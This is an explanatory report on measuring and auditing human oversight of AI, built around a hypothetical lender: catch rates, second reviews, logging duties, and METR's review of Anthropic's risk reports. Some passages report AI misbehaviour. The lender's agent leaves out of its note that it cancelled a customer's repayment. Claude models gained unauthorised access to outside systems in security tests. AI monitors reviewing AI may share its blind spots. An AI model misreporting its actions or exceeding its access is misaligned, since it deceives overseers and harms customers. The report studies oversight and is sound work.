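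Adding ten files with wrong recommendations each day would raise the share of wrong recommendations in the queue only from 5% to about 6%. Adding many more would make errors more common and so inflate the catch rate. After a month, the lender would have results from 200 added files, or about seven per officer if 28 officers share them. That is enough to judge the review process but not an individual officer.

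The lender can also place the error earlier and follow it through the whole process. For example, it might enter a misleading payslip before the income check, then record whether the income checker, the loan officer or nobody stops the loan. Pistillo and colleagues propose this kind of end-to-end measure because errors can get past several imperfect checks.

For people who supervise a running system, speed matters as much as detection, and a test that records only whether someone noticed a problem can count a slow response as a success. Pistillo and colleagues suggest adding up the time from the harmful action to the alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but 2.5 hours passed before the company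 stopped the run.

### Second reviews and later outcomes

Seeded cases are less efficient for measuring false overrides because false overrides are rare. If officers wrongly changed four of 200 correct test recommendations, the confidence interval for the false override rate would run from about 0.8% to 5%. The lender's review increases the number of wrong decisions if that rate is above about 3.2%, so this result would not show whether review helps.

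A better method is to have experienced officers decide a random sample of real files again. They should work from the original documents, with perhaps 30 minutes per file, and should not see the AI's recommendation or the first officer's decision. The lender should mix overridden and accepted files so the officers can't guess which is which.

Suppose they spend 100 hours re-examining 200 overrides from the past month and find that 78, or 39%, were mistakes. The officers make 49 overrides a day, so they overturn about 19 correct recommendations a day, with an interval of about 16 to 22. Even 22 is well below the 30 or so errors they correct, so the lender can be fairly confident that review reduces the number of wrong decisions.

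Missed errors are harder to find this way. Of the 951 recommendations the officers accept each day, about 20 are wrong. A random sample of 300 would take 150 hours to review and contain about six errors. That result would be consistent with nine to 41 missed errors a day, or a catch rate of 42% to 77%. This estimate is much less precise than the seeded test's, but it is based on real errors. If the estimated catch rate were 30% from the sample but 60% from the seeded test, the lender should suspect that its test cases were too easy.

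Second reviewers make mistakes too, so when their answer differs from the first officer's, a senior credit officer should decide without knowing who gave which answer. If she can't decide, the lender should report the file as disputed instead of counting it in one of the columns.

The lender can also learn from what happens after the decision. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track random samples of AI-generated work and record how people reviewed each output, what defects it had, how severe they were, and whether anyone found them during review, before the work went live, or afterwards. The lender could similarly record whether an officer caught an error, a colleague found it before the payout, or a borrower complained. If more errors started appearing after the payout, the lender would have reason to examine the review.

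Loan repayments take longer to provide evidence, and that evidence is less clear. A borrower may default on a sensible loan because he lost his job, or repay an unaffordable one by going without heating. The lender can learn more by comparing groups, for example by checking whether borrowers whom officers approved against the AI's advice default more often than others with similar finances.

### Comparing people, AI and the two together

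To learn whether it could do better by dividing the work differently, which none of these methods shows, the lender needs a trial that compares the AI alone, officers alone and officers with the AI. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that a working group on evaluation at the Dagstuhl seminar proposed measuring an AI system's performance with and without oversight and comparing different oversight designs. The group also recommended using both quantitative and qualitative methods and measuring overseers' knowledge and mental workload.

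The lender could run the trial on old applications, so no customer would be at risk. Senior officers would first agree on the right answer for each application. The lender would then assign each one at random to an officer who sees the AI's recommendation or to one who doesn't. Scoring the AI alone would take no extra staff time, because the lender has already recorded the AI's recommendations.

Suppose the AI is right on 95% of files, officers alone on 90%, and officers with the AI on 96.1%. Review would then be worthwhile, but it would add only 1.1 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, the lender would need officers to review about 3,200 files with the AI, which would take more than 530 hours at ten minutes per file. Five hundred files would be enough to show that officers alone are less accurate than the AI, because that difference is larger.

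Trials can also test changes to the review, and some plausible changes won't help. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which making physicians assess cases independently did not improve their oversight. If the lender wants its officers to record their own view first, it should try this with half of them before paying for the extra time from all of them.

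A small firm may not be able to afford any of this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* acknowledges that empirical tests need specialist skills and that their results may not apply in another setting. It suggests starting with a checklist and adding a test where the checklist is inconclusive. A firm that handles 20 files a day could have a second person redo two of them each day, and combine a year's results before drawing conclusions.

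### When the measurements mislead

Seeded cases may not resemble real errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises much of the research on oversight for using artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and a firm's own tests can have the same faults. Suppose 100 of the lender's 200 test files contain misread digits and the other 100 contain misunderstood bonuses. If officers catch 90 of the misread digits and 30 of the misunderstood bonuses, their overall catch rate is 60%. But if four out of five real errors involve bonuses, their catch rate on real errors is only 42%.

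The lender should therefore base its test cases on real errors, report the results for each kind of error separately and weight them by how common each kind is. It can find these errors in override records, complaints and second reviews. The tests will still leave out errors that nobody has noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

Pistillo and colleagues say that seeded tests probably overstate reviewers' actual performance, since people change their behaviour when they suspect a test. The lender should tell officers that it uses test files, to maintain trust, but keep the files rare, unmarked and without giveaways such as an old date. Officers might then check every file more carefully in case it is a test, which would be welcome, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends seeded faults partly to keep reviewers alert. But the measured catch rate would apply only while the tests continued.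 If bonuses depended on the results, officers would also have a reason to reject anything doubtful, so the lender should use the tests to improve the process rather than to rank people.

The lender's repayment records can reveal wrongful approvals but hardly any wrongful refusals, because refused applicants have no loan to repay. Officers who refused every difficult case would therefore appear to do well. Second reviewers can judge whether a refusal was reasonable on the documents, though they may share the first officer's mistaken assumptions about, say, self-employed people. The lender could also approve a small random share of the borderline applicants it would otherwise refuse, and see how many repay. It could do this only for people who can probably afford the loan, so it would learn nothing about the clearer refusals. Some of the borrowers would also get into financial difficulty.

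Averages can hide poor results for particular groups. Suppose 20 of the 50 daily errors concern self-employed applicants, and officers catch six of those and 24 of the other 30. Their overall catch rate is 60%, but it is 30% for the self-employed and 80% for everyone else. The lender should calculate the rate for each group and add more test files for smaller groups. If only ten of its 200 test files concerned the self-employed and officers caught three, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

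The lender can't do this for every group. Narrower groups, such as self-employed women under 30, contain fewer cases, and the lender may not hold data on characteristics such as ethnicity. The medical study argues that the organisations that deploy and supply AI systems may be better placed than busy physicians to detect bias across many cases. The lender's validator should therefore compare error rates and refusals across thousands of files, and the lender should not treat the officers' catch rate as evidence that the system is fair.

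## Records, audit and outside review

A lender that has measured its officers' catch rate still has to convince people who were not there, such as an auditor, a regulator or a customer with a complaint. They depend on what the lender recorded at the time.

Suppose the loan officer decides that the bus driver's £700 bonus is a one-off, counts his monthly income as £2,200 instead of £2,900, and refuses the £8,000 loan. Eight months later the driver complains that he gets the bonus every quarter. The complaints handler has to judge whether the refusal was reasonable given what the officer knew, which a log entry reading "AI: approve. Officer: refuse" doesn't show.

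### What to record about one decision

Phiri (2026) describes the same problem in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, using the example of a doctor who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Phiri argues that many organisations can show that an override happened, but far fewer can show what the doctor saw, which model version produced the recommendation, or whether the doctor could still intervene. The distinction between recording an override and recording its circumstances is useful, although Phiri gives no figures and has since developed a framework for such records.

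A full record for the driver's file might look like this:

| Item | Entry | What it helps someone judge later |
|---|---|---|
| Versions in use | Credit model 4.2, payslip reader 2.7, refusal threshold 8% | Whether a later update has removed the fault |
| What the officer saw | One payslip and three months of bank statements, then the AI's recommendation | Whether she could have known that the bonus was regular |
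| AI output and confidence | Approve, income £2,900, 12% chance of error | Whether the file needed a careful review |
| Time taken | Nine minutes | Whether she could have read the documents |
| Action | Changed the income to £2,200, then refused | What she did differently from the AI |
| Reason | "One-off bonus counted as regular pay" | Whether her reasoning was sound |
| Authority at that moment | Could correct, refuse, escalate or ask for another payslip without a countersignature | Whether she had a better option |

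With this record, the complaints handler can see that three months of statements would show a quarterly bonus only once. The officer could not tell whether the bonus was regular, but she could have asked for an older payslip. The lender should reconsider the application and tell its officers when to ask for more evidence.

Some of these facts exist only at the moment of the decision, as Royce Priem points out in a comment on Phiri's post. If the handler reopens the file eight months later, the software will show the current screen, which the developers may have redesigned since. If the button for requesting documents was broken at the time, nobody will be able to tell. The software must therefore save what it displayed and which actions were available. The officer should also enter her reason before anyone knows how the case turns out, because it is easy to invent a better one afterwards.

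One version number for a whole AI system is not enough, because suppliers and firms can update the models within it independently of one another, as members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium noted in June 2026. The aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends unique identifiers for datasets and for each run that produces a model, so that developers can trace a bad output back to the data behind it.

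The lender could keep its records manageable by doing what the consortium suggests and identifying the minimum evidence needed to diagnose a failure. It would list the likely failures, such as a misread document, an unclear policy or a rushed review, and record what it needs to tell them apart. It needs this information for accepted recommendations as well as overrides. If it kept details only of overrides, it would have good records of 49 decisions a day but almost nothing on the 20 errors its officers missed.

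### Logging duties under the AI Act

The lender's Irish subsidiary will have specific logging duties from December 2027. *Article 12* of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. A credit system's log could therefore meet Article 12 with no record of the loan officer.

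Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise. Financial firms keep them with the documents that EU financial services law already requires, according to the European Commission's text of Article 26. Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same six-month minimum for providers. Six months is too short for a lender, because the bus driver complained after eight months and a borrower may take even longer to fall behind on an unaffordable loan.

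Providers must keep documents about the system's design for much longer, ten years, as the software vendor Flux Point Studios points out. These documents include an assessment of the human oversight measures, according to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026). Long after the lender had deleted the evidence of what its officers did, a regulator could therefore still read how the provider expected them to oversee the system.

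### The privacy of overseers

Records of decisions also contain information about the employees who made them. An officer who reviews 36 files a day generates about 9,000 records a year, each showing how long she took. AI logs can contain operators' names and so fall under data protection law, according to the German privacy site datenschutz-notizen. The AI Act's minimum retention period helps a firm justify keeping the logs, but the firm must still balance retention against data protection rules.

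A manager with 9,000 review timings will be tempted to rank officers by speed. Officers who know this may rush, while those who worry about seeming careless may leave a file open while doing something else. Both behaviours make the timings less reliable as evidence of how people review.

The lender could store a code in place of each officer's name and let only the compliance department look up whose code it is, for example to investigate a complaint or check someone's training. Managers would see results for the whole team. This makes casual monitoring harder, but the records aren't anonymous, since colleagues in a team of 12 could often identify an officer from her shifts.

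If the subsidiary used another AI system to evaluate officers from these records, that system would probably be high-risk too, because the Act's list covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. The subsidiary would have to inform the officers and their representatives before using it.

### Turning records into an argument

Suppose the lender wants to claim that its reviewers reduce wrongful refusals by at least 20%. Its AI makes 25 wrongful refusals a day. Review cuts wrong decisions of all kinds from 50 a day to 39, or by 22%, so the claim looks safe.

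Officers correct 15 of the AI's 25 wrongful refusals each day, but they also turn 2% of its 675 correct approvals into refusals, which adds 13 or 14 wrongful ones. About 23 or 24 wrongful refusals remain, only 6% fewer than the AI makes alone. Most of the benefit of review comes from stopping wrongful approvals.

The lender could drop the claim or improve the review. Suppose it tells officers to ask for one more document before they change an approval to a refusal, and they then wrongly refuse only 1% of correct approvals. They would add about seven wrongful refusals a day, bringing the daily total to about 17, a third fewer than without review.

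The lender needs evidence for both parts of this calculation to support the claim. Officers corrected 120 of 200 test files with wrongful refusals. Senior officers then re-examined 200 cases in which an officer had turned an approval into a refusal, and found that 62 of those refusals were mistakes. If officers make about 22 such overrides a day, the estimated reduction is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 42%, all of which is above a fifth.

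The argument also depends on the test files being about as hard as real errors, the senior officers usually being right, and the AI still making about 25 wrongful refusals a day. The lender should list these assumptions beside the claim, with a way to check each.

The lender should also decide in advance what would refute the claim. A sensible rule is that the claim fails if the whole confidence interval falls short of a 20% reduction, and remains unproven if the interval includes 20%. Under the old procedure, the same tests would have given an interval from a 4% increase to a 16% reduction, so the lender would have had to withdraw the claim.

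Engineers call a structured argument of this kind an assurance case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a similar structure to argue that the risk from misalignment, meaning AI models acting on aims their developers did not intend, is low. It makes eight numbered claims, divides some into smaller ones and lists limitations, including that Anthropic's models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes. Numbering the claims makes it easier for a critic to accept some and reject others. A list of limitations is most useful when it states, for each one, what result would show it to be a real problem.

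### Whether a control exists, operates and works

An auditor can find that the lender has a control without learning whether anyone uses it or whether it does any good:

| Control | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it operates | Evidence that it achieves its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of refusals | Officers have written authority and a button to change the result | Records show that they open the documents and use the button | Wrongful refusals fall by at least a fifth |
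| Pausing payouts | The shift supervisor's account has the right access | Payments stop when she presses the button in a drill | No more than ten duplicate payments go out |
| Keeping records | A policy sets a retention period for the loan system | Staff can retrieve the driver's record | The complaints handler can reconstruct the decision |

Firms often have only the evidence in the second column. According to the IAPP, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover the AI systems in question or that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

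### Checks inside the firm

The lender's second line is the first of its three to test the argument. Its validator recalculates the reduction in wrongful refusals from the original records, because the system owner's summary might leave out inconvenient cases. She also chooses the test files. Her main weakness is that she knows the system well and may share its developers' ideas about how it fails.

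The validator's results can also go out of date overnight. Carl Ireland, head of regulatory risk at the consultancy Jaywing, warns in *The Mills Review: a smart long-term plan with a near-term problem* (2026) that a supplier can change a model without notice and invalidate earlier tests. He advises firms to validate each use of AI as a unit, including the language model, its instructions and the documents it retrieves. His firm advises lenders on this, so he has a commercial interest in the issue. The lender could address part of the problem with little work by running 200 stored applications after every update and having the validator investigate if more than a few recommendations changed.

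Internal auditors check whether the validator and everyone else involved in oversight did their work. An auditor might pick 25 decision records and compare each with the original documents. If 4% of all records were faulty, she would have a 64% chance of finding at least one, so finding none would be fairly weak evidence that the fault rate is below 4%.

A sample of records cannot reveal a decision that nobody recorded, so an auditor looking for one has to start from a different source, such as the bank's list of payments. If the bank paid out 700 loans on Tuesday and the lender has 696 approval records, four records are missing.

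### Certifiers and regulators

A certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 reads policies, interviews staff and samples records to check whether the firm follows its own procedures for managing AI and meets the standard. Certificates normally last three years, with smaller audits in between. The standard sets no minimum catch rate for errors, so a certified lender could have good procedures and still get poor results. The certificate may also cover only part of the firm. If its scope is "development of AI systems", the certifier may not have interviewed any loan officers. The firm also pays the certifier, which gives the certifier some reason to be less demanding.

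Regulators can require answers from a firm, punish it, and compare it with other firms. Members of the Bank of England's consortium observed that related errors could spread gradually across several firms and become apparent only when the firms are compared. If six lenders bought the same payslip-reading software, each might notice a few misread bonuses and dismiss them, while a regulator with figures from all six would see the pattern.

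A regulator has limited time for each firm and usually starts from the firm's own account. Mills recommended that the FCA use AI in its supervision, which could include monitoring firms' results almost in real time. That would save time, but Ireland warns that it would also produce false alarms at first, and that firms could automatically pass their systems' errors to the regulator.

### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

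An independent evaluator can spend longer on one firm's evidence than a regulator usually can. For example, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and their developers' safety claims, assessed Anthropic's argument about misalignment, including its evidence on monitoring, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers read the internal version of the risk report, which contains material that Anthropic left out of the public one.

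They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and in its ability to detect a higher risk, and the private material lowered their opinion of its monitoring.

An outside reader could similarly agree that the lender harms few customers but credit the AI's accuracy instead of the officers' review. The difference would matter as soon as the lender entered a new market where the AI made more mistakes, because its argument for safety would depend on officers whose review had not produced its earlier good results.

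The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and they did not change their conclusions. In October, Anthropic announced closer access for METR. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), six METR staff now have nearly the same access as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis.

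Giving an evaluator more access does not necessarily let the public see more. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up the company's research, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and described the important evidence it had to leave out. Readers can therefore tell how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the conclusions.

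Critics question whether METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that it has such ties and that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar connections would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

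METR has criticised Anthropic in public despite these ties. METR (2026) found in May that the evidence in an earlier risk report, including a staff survey, did not adequately support one of the report's conclusions. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. These criticisms are some evidence of independent judgement, but they do not answer Gyges's point about authority. METR can advise Anthropic but, without a banking supervisor's legal powers, cannot make it change anything.

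A lender could reduce these problems by giving its outside evaluator a fixed-term contract, with the right to choose files from a complete list and to disclose every redaction. Customers' names would still need protection, but the evaluator could publish error rates without them.

### When an AI system produces the evidence

After the Mills Review, Ireland raised a problem that affects all these checks. If an AI system makes decisions and also writes the records of them, a firm may be relying on the system's own account as evidence of good conduct. Biased decisions could then appear as compliant in the firm's reports. Ireland says the review gives little guidance on whether such evidence is acceptable.

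The lender's agent could cause this problem. When it proposed charging the nurse a late fee, its note left out that the agent had cancelled her repayment. A monthly report compiled from such notes would count the fee as justified.

With independent logging, the lender's account software, which the agent doesn't control, would store each account's history where the agent couldn't edit or delete it. Anyone who looked up the nurse's account would then see the cancellation.

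The same log would be little help in the bus driver's case, because it would accurately record that the AI had read £2,900 on his payslip. An independent log can show what a system did, but someone still has to judge whether it was right. The log also won't record anything that happens in software the lender has not connected to it. Digital seals can reveal whether an entry was tampered with later, but not whether it was wrong from the start.

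Preparing records for an outside review can expose gaps in a firm's own search of its logs. Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search found three incidents but missed a set of relevant transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff noticed the missing transcripts only while assembling records for an outside review by METR.

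Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. People would have needed more than 150,000 hours to review them at one minute each. The new search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding them again is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that Claude would recognise a very different kind of incident, because all four came from tests built by the same partner. Claude was also reviewing the behaviour of Claude models, and could share their blind spots.

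Firms that use AI for many decisions will have to use AI to read some of their records. In the discussion of Phiri's post, Remy Wehrung expects automated monitors to collect most evidence of oversight, because people could not do it on that scale. Mototsugu Shiraki replies that a monitor can verify that a review took place but can't supply the reviewer's reasons if nobody recorded them. The lender should therefore not let a language model write the officer's reason, because then even the files she had not read would contain a fluent explanation.

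Ireland recommends placing independent human checks between a firm's decision systems and its reports to the regulator. At the lender, an employee from the risk department could pick 50 report entries at random each week and compare them with payslips, bank statements and customers' letters. If 5% of the entries were wrong, a week's sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one wrong entry. The employee should also phone a few customers, since the nurse could explain in one sentence what was wrong with her late fee.
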